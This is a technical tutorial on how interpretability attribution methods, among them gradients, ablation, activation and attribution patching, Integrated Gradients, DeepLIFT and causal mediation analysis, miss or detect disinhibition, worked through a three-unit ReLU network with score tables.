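# Detecting computations carried out through inhibition and disinhibition in neural networks

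## Inhibition, disinhibition and the methods for finding causes in a network

A neural network computes its output through many small numerical parts, and interpretability researchers try to find which of them caused a particular output. Many of their methods look for parts that push the output up. A part can also raise the output indirectly, by suppressing another part that was lowering it. The same thing happens in the brain, where neuroscientists call it disinhibition.

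When a driver releases the handbrake of a car parked on a hill, the car rolls away. A list of the forces driving the rolling car would include gravity but nothing from the driver. Yet gravity was already pulling on the car, and the car started moving only because the driver released the brake. Several standard methods for explaining neural networks produce lists of this kind, so it matters whether they miss causes that act by removing inhibition.

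### Inhibition, disinhibition and the sign rule

Call any part of a network that takes a value during a run a unit, and the value it takes on a given input its activation. A simple unit works in two steps. It multiplies each incoming activation by a number that belongs to the connection, the weight, then adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias. The sum, or pre-activation, then goes through an activation function. The one that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

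ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

ReLU outputs 0 for a pre-activation of −0.1, for one of −50, and for that of a unit that received no input. The activation alone therefore doesn't show whether other units suppressed a unit or it had no input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, raises this objection to an earlier explanation method that uses values taken after the ReLU.

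One unit inhibits another when raising the first unit's activation lowers the second's. This definition is causal, as is that of Hesse and colleagues, who add a concept to the input and check whether a neuron's activation falls. Correlation is not enough to show inhibition, because two units that never respond to the same image may have no influence on each other.

The plainest source of inhibition is a negative weight. Under ReLU, though, a negative weight can only lower a unit that something else is raising. When Hesse and colleagues construct a neuron that responds to the absence of a concept, they therefore need two ingredients: negative weights from the units that detect the concept, and a source of positive drive that keeps the neuron active when the concept is missing. Another active unit can supply the drive, and so can a bias. (Letting off a handbrake on level ground moves nothing.)

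If unit A inhibits unit B and B inhibits unit C, then activating A lowers B's activity, and C's activity rises if something is driving it. That rise is called disinhibition. *Prefrontal Disinhibition in Social Fear*, a review of circuits in the front of the brain, defines it the same way for cells: one type of inhibitory cell acts on another type and so removes the inhibition that the other was producing. Some neuroscientists use the word more loosely. The definition quoted in *Disinhibition, an emerging pharmacology of learning and memory* requires only "a selective and transient reduction of synaptic inhibition" in the cells that carry the output, whatever caused it. The stricter sense is more useful for finding causes in a network, because the goal is to find the unit that did the silencing.

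The sign of an effect along a chain follows from multiplication. Let the weight from A to B be w₁ and the weight from B to C be w₂. While B and C are both active, a small rise of Δ in A changes C by

w₁ · w₂ · Δ

With weights of −2 and −3, raising A by Δ changes C by +6Δ, so two negative links in a row have a positive effect. Raising the first unit in a chain raises the last if the number of negative links is even and lowers it if the number is odd. ReLU cannot reverse the sign because its slope is either 1 or 0, but where the slope is 0 the chain transmits no change. If A also reaches C by other routes, each route has its own sign, and mediation analysis provides terms for dividing the total effect into direct and indirect parts.

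### What a transformer adds

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

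Attention heads and MLP layers both add to the residual stream. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a weighted sum over those positions. The weights come from the softmax function, so they are positive and add up to one. Raising a head's attention to one token therefore lowers its attention to the rest, which is a form of inhibition that needs no negative weight. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons much like the simple unit above, often with a smoother function in place of ReLU. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits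 into probabilities.

Each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so one part can cancel another's output by adding the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues found that some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and that some attention heads show a similar pattern. These parts may be clearing out information that earlier layers left in the stream. The sign rule also applies to "virtual weights", which Elhage and colleagues compute by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one, however many layers lie in between. A negative virtual weight acts like a negative connection, apart from the effect of a rescaling step that transformers apply before each layer.

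### Features and why most of them are zero

Single neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to rewrite the activations as a sum of learned directions, called features, which often match a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one place in the model, while a transcoder uses features to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.

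These tools are trained to produce an accurate reconstruction with few active features. This second requirement, called sparsity, rests on the idea that any one passage of text involves few of the concepts a model can represent, and it keeps the list of active features short enough for a person to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and the rest are at zero. Nearly all of these are at zero because their concepts have nothing to do with the text, but a feature that another feature has just suppressed has the same value.

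### The methods and the questions behind them

Here, y is the output score under study, usually a logit or the difference between two logits, and a is a unit's activation. The score becomes y[a ← v] when a researcher sets a to v and recomputes the later parts of the network.

Gradient attribution starts from the derivative

∂y/∂a

which tells how fast the output would change for a very small change in the unit. Multiplying by the activation gives a · ∂y/∂a, an estimate of how much the unit's present activation matters. Ferrando and colleagues describe the step as one from sensitivity to importance. The estimate is exact if the output responds to the unit in a straight line through the origin. A refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Many gradient methods report only the size of a score. That discards the sign, and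 the sign is all that separates a unit that excites from one that inhibits.

Direct contribution, which the literature calls direct logit attribution, uses the fact that the logits are a sum. Take the vector that a head or neuron added to the residual stream, and multiply it by the column of the final matrix that belongs to the token in question:

direct contribution = (the unit's output vector) · (the token's column)

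The result is how much the unit added to that token's score through its direct connection to the output. It excludes any effect the unit had by changing later units.

Ablation asks what would happen without the unit. A researcher replaces the activation with zero, or with its average ā over many inputs, and measures the change:

y[a ← 0] − y  or  y[a ← ā] − y

If ablating a unit lowers the output, the unit was supporting it, and if ablating the unit raises the output, the unit was holding it down. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider replacing an activation with its average slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations, though for a ReLU neuron or a sparse feature it means "off". *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models trained to score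 answers, warns more strongly that zero ablation by construction puts the network in a state outside its normal range, so the damage may partly reflect how unusual that state is.

Activation patching replaces the activation with a real one, from a run on a second input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one unit with its saved value, and see how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris. With a′ and y′ for the activation and score on the contrast input, the two directions are

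noising: y[a ← a′] − y

denoising: y′[a′ ← a] − y′

Noising starts from the run that shows the behaviour and tests whether the unit is necessary for it, while denoising starts from the contrast run and tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can disagree. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either A or B is enough, denoising finds both, while noising either one alone has no effect. Disinhibition tends to be the first case, since the output needs a drive and also needs the inhibitor to be off, so the choice between noising and denoising is likely to matter. The choice of contrast input matters too, because patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. A unit that behaves the same on both will show no effect, however much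 the model depends on it.

The choice of y also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the log-probability of an answer can rise because its own logit rose or because the logits of other answers fell, and that we can't tell which from the log-probability alone. They trust the difference between two logits most, but it is ambiguous in a similar way, and they advise looking at the individual logits too.

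Patching one unit at a time is slow, because every unit needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching gets round this with an estimate that multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient:

(a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a ≈ y[a ← a′] − y

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, and the estimate is accurate to the extent that the output changes linearly between a and a′. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the estimate for every unit at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He proposed the technique as a way to generate hypotheses, and concluded that false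 negatives therefore do more harm than false positives. Activation patching will later reveal that a unit scored too high, but few people go back to test one that scored near zero. The approach is still in regular use. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering models towards or away from refusing, uses a variant with integrated gradients.

### Two other things called suppression

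The word "suppression" has a different meaning in work on sparse autoencoders, where "feature suppression" is another name for shrinkage, as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes. A common training penalty, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the feature activations, so training shrinks all of them, including those that should be large. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this directly by keeping the autoencoder's choice of active features and refitting only their sizes. This raised the sizes by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. Refitting did not change the average size for an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features and has no L1 penalty. Shrinkage is therefore a bias in the autoencoder, not inhibition between units of the model under study.

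In statistics, a suppressor variable is one that has no correlation with the outcome and still improves the prediction when it enters a regression. Imagine one microphone that records a voice plus the hum of a fan, and a second that records only the hum. The second recording says nothing about the voice, but subtracting it cleans up the first. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the standardised coefficient of the second of two predictors as

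β₂ = (r(y,2) − r(1,2) · r(y,1)) / (1 − r(1,2)²)

where r stands for the correlation between two variables. Set r(y,2) to zero and β₂ is still −r(1,2) · r(y,1) / (1 − r(1,2)²), which is not zero as long as the first predictor correlates with both the outcome and the second. The complaint in this literature runs opposite to the one about disinhibition. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) faults popular attribution methods for giving suppressor variables importance that they do not deserve, whereas a disinhibiting unit risks getting too little. The subjects do touch, since a network that cleaned up the voice would do it through a negative weight on the hum. But a suppressor variable gets its name from correlations in the data, and inhibition is a causal relation inside the network.

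### Three suspicions

There are three reasons to suspect that the standard methods miss suppression. One is that they give a silenced unit no credit, because its activation is zero. Gradient times activation and direct contribution both multiply by the activation, as do the links in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which show how the active features on one prompt influence each other and the output. The underlying assumption appears in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which explains why a network does not use all its parameters on every input and states that a ReLU neuron at zero has no causal effect on anything downstream. In a review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues observe that attribution graphs do not explain why a model *didn't* behave differently, and they list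 the search for important suppressive links as an open question.

Saturation can also hide a cause from gradient-based methods. Where a unit's response is flat, a small change in its input has almost no effect, so the gradient is zero or close to it, even if a large change would alter the output a great deal. Opposed effects can also cancel. If a unit raises the output by one route and lowers it by another, the two effects can add up to nearly zero. Kramár and colleagues name saturation and cancellation as the two sources of false negatives they found in attribution patching. A network of three units is small enough to check for all three problems by hand.

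## A three-unit example and what each method reports

Three units are enough to show disinhibition: a signal S, an inhibitor B and an output Y. S is either 0 or 1, and the other two follow from it:

B = ReLU(1 − 2S)

Y = ReLU(2 − 3B)

With S = 0, B's sum is 1, so B is 1. Y's sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so Y is 0. With S = 1, B's sum is −1, so B is 0 and no longer subtracts from Y's bias of 2, which leaves Y at 2. Turning S on raises Y by 2, even though both of the network's connections have negative weights. B and Y each combine a negative weight with a source of positive drive, here a bias, as the absence-detecting neuron of Hesse and colleagues does.

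This network is small enough that we know the right answer. S has an effect of +2 on Y, all of it through B. A good method should credit S for the output and also identify B.

### Gradients and direct contributions

The gradient of Y with respect to S is the slope of Y with respect to B times the slope of B with respect to S. With S = 1, Y falls by 3 for every unit of B, but B's input sum is −1, which is on the flat part of ReLU, so a small change in S doesn't change B. The product is −3 × 0 = 0. With S = 0, the slope of B with respect to S is −2, but Y is on the flat part of its ReLU, so the product is 0 × −2 = 0. The gradient for S is therefore zero in both runs, even though S completely controls the output.

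This is saturation, and switching to the other run doesn't help, because one of the two units is flat either way.

Gradient times activation does worse than the gradient alone, giving zero for both S and B in both runs. B has a gradient of −3 but an activation of 0 when S = 1, and an activation of 1 but a gradient of 0 when S = 0.

Direct contribution measures each term in Y's sum. With S = 1, these are −3 × 0 from B and 2 from the bias, so the bias gets all the credit. S gets none in either run because no connection leads from S to Y. This correctly lists what is adding to Y at that moment, but it can't explain why the runs differ, because the bias was also 2 in the run where Y was 0. With S = 0, B's direct contribution is −3, so the method finds an inhibitor while it is active but misses it once another unit has silenced it.

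### Ablation and patching

When S = 1, B is already 0, so setting it to zero changes nothing. When S = 0, setting B to zero raises Y from 0 to 2. Researchers naturally look for the causes of a behaviour in the run where it occurs, here S = 1, and one who zero-ablates units only in that run will conclude that B plays no part.

Mean ablation does better because it detects B in both runs. If S is on half the time, B's average is 0.5, and replacing B with that value gives Y = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Y falls by 1.5 in the run with S = 1 and rises by 0.5 in the run with S = 0. But the size of the effect depends on the data. If S is on for 90% of inputs, B's average is 0.1 and Y falls by only 0.3 in the S = 1 run. If S is on for 10%, the average is 0.9 and Y falls by the full 2.

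Mean ablation also fails for S in the run where S keeps B silent. Setting S to its average of 0.5 makes B's sum exactly 0, so B stays silent and Y stays at 2. Mean ablation therefore gives S an effect of 0, while zero ablation gives the correct effect of −2.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of what the unit carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm from false information in the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one. Setting B to 0 when S = 0 is pure spoofing, because B is 0 when S is on. Spoofing is a flaw when measuring how much information B carries, but it is useful when looking for inhibitors because it reveals them.

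To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the unit with the constant that does the least damage on average. Suppose S is on half the time and damage is the squared error in Y. The best constant for B is then 1/3, which gives Y = 1 in both runs and an average error of 1. The average error is 1.25 with B's mean, and 2 with either zero or resample ablation, which uses B's value from a randomly chosen input. The optimal constant reveals B's effect in both runs, changing Y by −1 in one and +1 in the other. However, Li and Janson's importance score is the increase in error, which is positive whichever way the output moves, so it cannot distinguish an inhibitory unit from an excitatory one.

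The choice of replacement value matters at least as much in real models. Li and Janson tested the language model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the extra damage from zero and mean ablation to spoofing.

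Activation patching gives B an effect of the correct size in both runs. Putting B's value of 1 from the S = 0 run into the S = 1 run lowers Y by 2, and putting its value of 0 from the S = 1 run into the S = 0 run raises Y by 2. The network produces both values in normal operation. One objection to zero ablation is that it takes a network out of its normal range, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues as extending this objection to mean ablation. In this network the objection applies only to mean ablation, because B is sometimes 0 but never 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, and this example supports their advice.

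Noising and denoising agree in this example only because the drive is a bias, which is the same in both runs. Suppose the drive came from another input D instead, with Y = ReLU(2D − 3B), and that D and S are both on in one run and both off in the other. Noising B would still lower Y by 2, but denoising B would have no effect because D would be off. If the contrast input also had S = 1, patching B would have no effect in any version of the network.

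Attribution patching replaces the second run of the network with a linear estimate. For B with S = 1, the difference in activation is +1 and the gradient is −3, so the estimate is −3, while the true value is −2. The estimate is too large in magnitude because Y reaches zero when B is 2/3 and can't fall any further. With S = 0, the difference is −1 and the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0, while the true value is +2. For S, the estimate is 0 in both runs.

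Trained models show the same kind of error. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections in a model correlated only weakly with true patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the real effects. For the worst outlier, the true response was curved and the linear estimate overshot it. Kramár and colleagues also found that the linear approximation is particularly poor for attention when one or both endpoints are saturated. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still treats the adequacy of the approximation as an open problem. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add a second-order term for language models, but this would change nothing in the three-unit example because ReLU has no curvature except at its corner.

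### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Researchers who score the importance of inputs have known about saturation for years. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses the problem with a formal requirement called the sensitivity axiom. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs on the two differ, the axiom requires a nonzero score for that feature.

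Their example of how the gradient breaks the axiom is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. The function is itself a disinhibition circuit, because x silences the unit ReLU(1 − x), which holds the output down through the minus sign in front of it.

Their solution was Integrated Gradients, with a straight line as the path from the baseline to the input. For a feature with value x and baseline value x′, the score is

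(x − x′) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x at the point a fraction α of the way along the line) dα

In their example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) repeats the example but gives the score as 2, which cannot be right because the output changes by only 1.

For the three-unit network, let S rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Until S reaches 1/6, B falls from 1 to 2/3 and Y stays at 0. Between 1/6 and 1/2, B falls from 2/3 to 0 and Y climbs with a slope of (−3) × (−2) = 6. From 1/2 onwards B is silent and Y stays at 2. The score for S is the slope times the length of the middle stretch:

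6 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 2

So Integrated Gradients credits S correctly, but all of that credit comes from values of S that the network never receives. In practice, the method samples a limited number of points on the line, and only those in the middle stretch contribute. Sampling the midpoints of two equal steps gives S a credit of 3, four steps give 1.5, and ten give 1.8. Walker and colleagues call this stretch the decision region and sample it more densely.

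DeepLIFT reaches the same total with no integral. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare every unit with its value on a reference input. Their rescale rule replaces the slope of each ReLU by the ratio of the actual changes, output change over input change. Take S = 0 as the reference and S = 1 as the input:

- B's sum goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while B goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio is 1/2, and with the weight of −2 the multiplier from S to B is −1.
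- Y's sum goes from −1 to 2, a change of 3, while Y goes from 0 to 2. The ratio is 2/3, and with the weight of −3 the multiplier from B to Y is −2.

Multipliers follow the chain rule, as derivatives do, so the multiplier from S to Y is (−1) × (−2) = 2. S changed by 1, so its score is 2 × 1 = 2. The bias gets a score of 0 because it is the same on the reference input. Gradient times input can give a bias a large score. In the paper's example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input just above 10, gradient times input assigns about +10 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is barely above 0.

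Both methods extend to hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a unit's conductance as the part of the Integrated Gradients score that flows through it. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this equals the sum, along the path, of the gradient for the unit times each small change in its activation. For B, the gradient is −3 as its activation falls from 2/3 to 0, which gives (−3) × (−2/3) = +2. DeepLIFT also gives +2. B gets full credit in a run where its activation is 0 because these methods score how far a unit has moved from its reference. The plus sign reflects the fall in B's activation, and B is still an inhibitor. The 2 for S and the 2 for B measure the same effect at two places, so they shouldn't be added.

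### Why passing this test is not enough

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. When a network has a single input, a complete method must assign it the whole difference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) points out more generally that completeness and sensitivity together fully determine the scores for some models. The score of 2 for S is therefore weak evidence that these methods handle disinhibition well.

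A second input can defeat them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

The ReLU inhibits the output. The input i₁ drives both the output and the ReLU, and i₂ inhibits the ReLU. Let i₁ = 2 and i₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. The output is 2. If i₂ were 0, the ReLU would rise to 2 and the output would fall to 0, so the output depends completely on i₂. But along the straight line from the baseline, i₂ stays larger than i₁ as both grow, so the ReLU stays at 0. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes 2 to i₁ and 0 to i₂, and so does the rescale rule.

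DeepLIFT has an alternative rule for such cases, RevealCancel. It treats the positive and negative changes reaching a unit separately and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other. This gives each input a contribution of 1. According to the DeepLIFT paper, the drawback is that the rule can assign contributions to noise that never pushed a unit over its threshold.

It is less clear how often this matters in trained networks. In the DeepLIFT experiments on handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to the researchers that saturation is uncommon on that task. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* cites earlier theoretical and experimental work in which Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT behave much like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. But in a simulated genetics task that required detecting two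 DNA patterns together, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the rescale rule all sometimes missed one of the patterns, an error that RevealCancel corrected.

Ablation can also be a misleading standard for comparing these methods. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring filters (groups of neurons that look for one pattern across an image) in an image classifier. Scores from gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.79 for conductance. They warn that ablating filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient, so it favours gradient times activation.

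The three-unit network gives another reason to doubt ablation tests that set a filter to zero. When S = 1, such a test gives B an effect of 0, which agrees with gradient times activation and counts against conductance, although conductance is right. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje instead clamped each neuron to its value on the reference input. For B that value is 1, and clamping B to it lowers Y by 2, which supports conductance.

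### Reading the weights

Multiplying the weights along the path, without running the network, gives (−2) × (−3) = +6. The sign is correct, which is all the sign rule from the previous section requires. The size is correct only in the middle range of S, where neither unit's output is flat. For the full step from S = 0 to S = 1, the product predicts a rise of 6, three times the actual rise.

The product also doesn't tell us whether the network uses the path on a particular input. If we change only B's bias, from 1 to −1, B is silent whether S is on or off, Y is always 2, and S has no effect, but the product is still +6. If we instead change only Y's bias, from 2 to −1, we remove the drive to Y, so Y is always 0, and the product is again +6. We can use the weights to list possible disinhibitory paths, including those through units that are currently silent, but we have to run the network to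 find out which paths are in use.

### The unit, the run and the reference

The table collects the scores, with S on for half of the inputs.

| Method | Unit | Run with S = 1 | Run with S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | S | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | B | −3 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | S or B | 0 | 0 |
| Direct contribution | S | 0 | 0 |
| Direct contribution | B | 0 | −3 |
| Zero ablation | S | −2 | 0 |
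| Zero ablation | B | 0 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | S | 0 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | B | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Activation patching | S or B | −2 | +2 |
| Attribution patching | S | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | B | −3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, other run as reference | S or B | +2 | −2 |

The last row agrees with activation patching, but its signs are opposite because it measures the change from the reference to the actual run, while patching measures the change away from the actual run.

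Direct contribution and zero ablation detect B only when it is active, while attribution patching detects it only when it is silent. Someone who wants to know why Y is high will probably study the run with S = 1, where B is silent. In that run, zero ablation detects only S and attribution patching detects only B, so neither method alone would reveal the whole chain.

The choice of reference matters just as much. Integrated Gradients gives S a score of 2 from a baseline of 0 and a score of 0 from a baseline of 0.5, because Y doesn't change as S rises above 0.5. Both baselines are normal choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros and the population mean among the common references. It concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs along with the scores. It also cites a comparison of six methods on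 four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For disinhibition, the reference has to be a state in which the inhibitor was active, because otherwise there is no release from inhibition to measure.

Activation patching performs best in this example, but the test is easy because the contrast input differs in exactly the right way and there is only one route from S to Y. A second inhibitor doing the same job as B would hide B's effect in the run with S = 0.

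### Smooth activation functions

Many of these zeros are exact only because ReLU is exactly flat. A common smooth alternative is GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define as x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope, as *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives it, is

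Φ(x) + x · φ(x)

with φ for the normal density. Putting GELU in place of both ReLUs and keeping the weights and biases gives Y = 2.46 with S = 1 and Y = −0.16 with S = 0, so the true effect of S is now 2.62. The scores change as follows:

| Score | S = 1, ReLU | S = 1, GELU | S = 0, ReLU | S = 0, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for S | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | +0.77 |
| Gradient × activation for B | 0 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.30 |
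| Direct contribution of B | 0 | +0.48 | −3 | −2.52 |
| Zero ablation of B | 0 | −0.51 | +2 | +2.11 |
| Attribution patching of B | −3 | −3.12 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Activation patching of B | −2 | −2.62 | +2 | +2.62 |
| Direct contribution of S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With GELU, most of the zeros are gone, but the new values are unreliable, and the gradient for S in the run with S = 1 even has the wrong sign. GELU's output is negative for negative sums, with its minimum at a sum of about −0.75, and it rises back towards zero as the sum becomes more negative. B's sum is −1, which is below that point, so raising S slightly makes B less negative and lowers Y. Attribution patching would therefore predict that turning S off raises Y by 0.52, but Y actually falls by 2.62.

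A smooth function that always rises, such as softplus, log(1 + eˣ), avoids the wrong sign. In this network it gives slopes for S of 1.20 and 0.55, while the true change is 1.22. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) points out that softplus also becomes nearly flat when its input is far below zero, so the problem would return for a strongly silenced unit.

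Integrated Gradients is less affected by the choice of activation function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the method's scores for a ReLU network match its scores for softplus approximations of that network. With GELU, Integrated Gradients gives S the full 2.62, as completeness requires.

Exact zeros also reappear when researchers describe a model using sparse features, whatever activation function its neurons use. S's direct contribution is zero under every activation function.

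## Mediation analysis when direct and indirect effects oppose each other

Psychologists encountered opposed effects long before anyone looked for them in neural networks. In their standard example, more intelligent assembly-line workers make fewer errors, other things being equal, but they also get bored more easily, and bored workers make more errors. The two effects can cancel, so a researcher who measures only intelligence and errors may find no relationship.

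Mediation analysis separates the two routes. Call the cause X, the outcome Y and the variable in between, the mediator, M. Leaving out constants and random error, the linear version is

M = aX

Y = c′X + bM

total effect = c′ + ab

Here c′ is the direct effect and ab is the indirect effect. Suppose an extra point of intelligence directly removes 6 errors a month and adds 2 points of boredom, and each point of boredom adds 3 errors a month. The total effect is −6 + 2 × 3 = 0. Statisticians call mediation inconsistent when c′ and ab have opposite signs.

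MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, used the worker example to argue that data alone can't distinguish mediation from confounding. In mediation, confounding and suppression, a researcher adds a third variable, M, to a regression of Y on X and measures how much the coefficient of X changes. If X causes M, the change is an indirect effect. If M causes both X and Y, the change is bias from a confounder. If the coefficient grows when M is added, the effect is suppression in the statistical sense. The researcher therefore needs to know which variable causes which. This is much less of a problem in a neural network, because the order of computation fixes the direction of every connection.

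Researchers used to test for mediation only if X and Y were associated. That rule would exclude the worker example, and many now reject it. *Number of children and maternal mental health*, a study set in China, found no significant association between the two among employed mothers, but still tested mediators and found an indirect effect on anxiety through family conflict of 0.045 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.072). A search for important units that keeps only those with a large total effect repeats the old rule, and will miss units whose direct and indirect effects cancel.

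In disinhibition, X lowers a mediator that itself lowers Y, so a and b are both negative and the indirect effect ab is positive. The direct and indirect effects oppose each other only if X also lowers Y directly.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

The linear formula gives each path a single number, but in a ReLU network the strength of a path depends on which units are active. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl gave definitions that work for any system. Let X change from x* to x. Write M(x) for the value that M takes when X is x, and Y(x, m) for the outcome with X at x and M forced to m. Then

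total effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed. One of Pearl's examples is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely, so its indirect effect is protective. The total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant, while the direct effect reflects the biology of the pill and carries over better from one population to another.

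A natural direct effect holds the mediator M at the value it had before the change, whereas a controlled direct effect holds it at a value the researcher chooses. The natural direct effect is hard to measure in people because it can require observing the same person both with and without the treatment. This difficulty doesn't arise in a neural network, because a researcher can run the same input as often as needed and overwrite any activation.

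For the three-unit network, let S go from 0 to 1 with B as the mediator. B is 1 when S is 0, and 0 when S is 1, so

total effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) = 2 − 0 = 2

natural direct effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 0 − 0 = 0

natural indirect effect = Y(0, 0) − Y(0, 1) = 2 − 0 = 2

The direct contribution of S to Y was also 0, which is correct because S has no direct connection to Y. But the relevant value for explaining why Y rose is 2.

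B is connected to Y, but its direct contribution in the run with S = 1 is also 0, because the method compares B with zero, whereas Pearl's definitions compare it with the value it had before S changed.

### Why the two effects need not add up

In the three-unit network, 0 and 2 add up to the total. That depends on S having no direct connection to Y. Give it one with a weight of −2:

Y = ReLU(2 − 3B − 2S)

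With S = 0, B holds Y at 0. With S = 1, B is silent, but S itself cancels the bias, so Y is still 0 and the total effect is 0. The natural indirect effect is still 2, because silencing B while S = 0 gives Y = 2. The natural direct effect would have to be −2 for the two effects to sum to the total, but it is 0, because Y is already at its floor while B is on.

Pearl proved the relation that does always hold:

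total effect (x* to x) = natural indirect effect (x* to x) − natural direct effect (x back to x*)

Going back from S = 1 to S = 0 while B stays silent raises Y from 0 to 2, so the subtraction gives the correct total effect, 2 − 2 = 0. In a linear system, going back has the opposite effect of going forward, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. They may not add up when the effect of the cause depends on the level of the mediator. Pearl gives an extreme example in which a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treated patient recovers.

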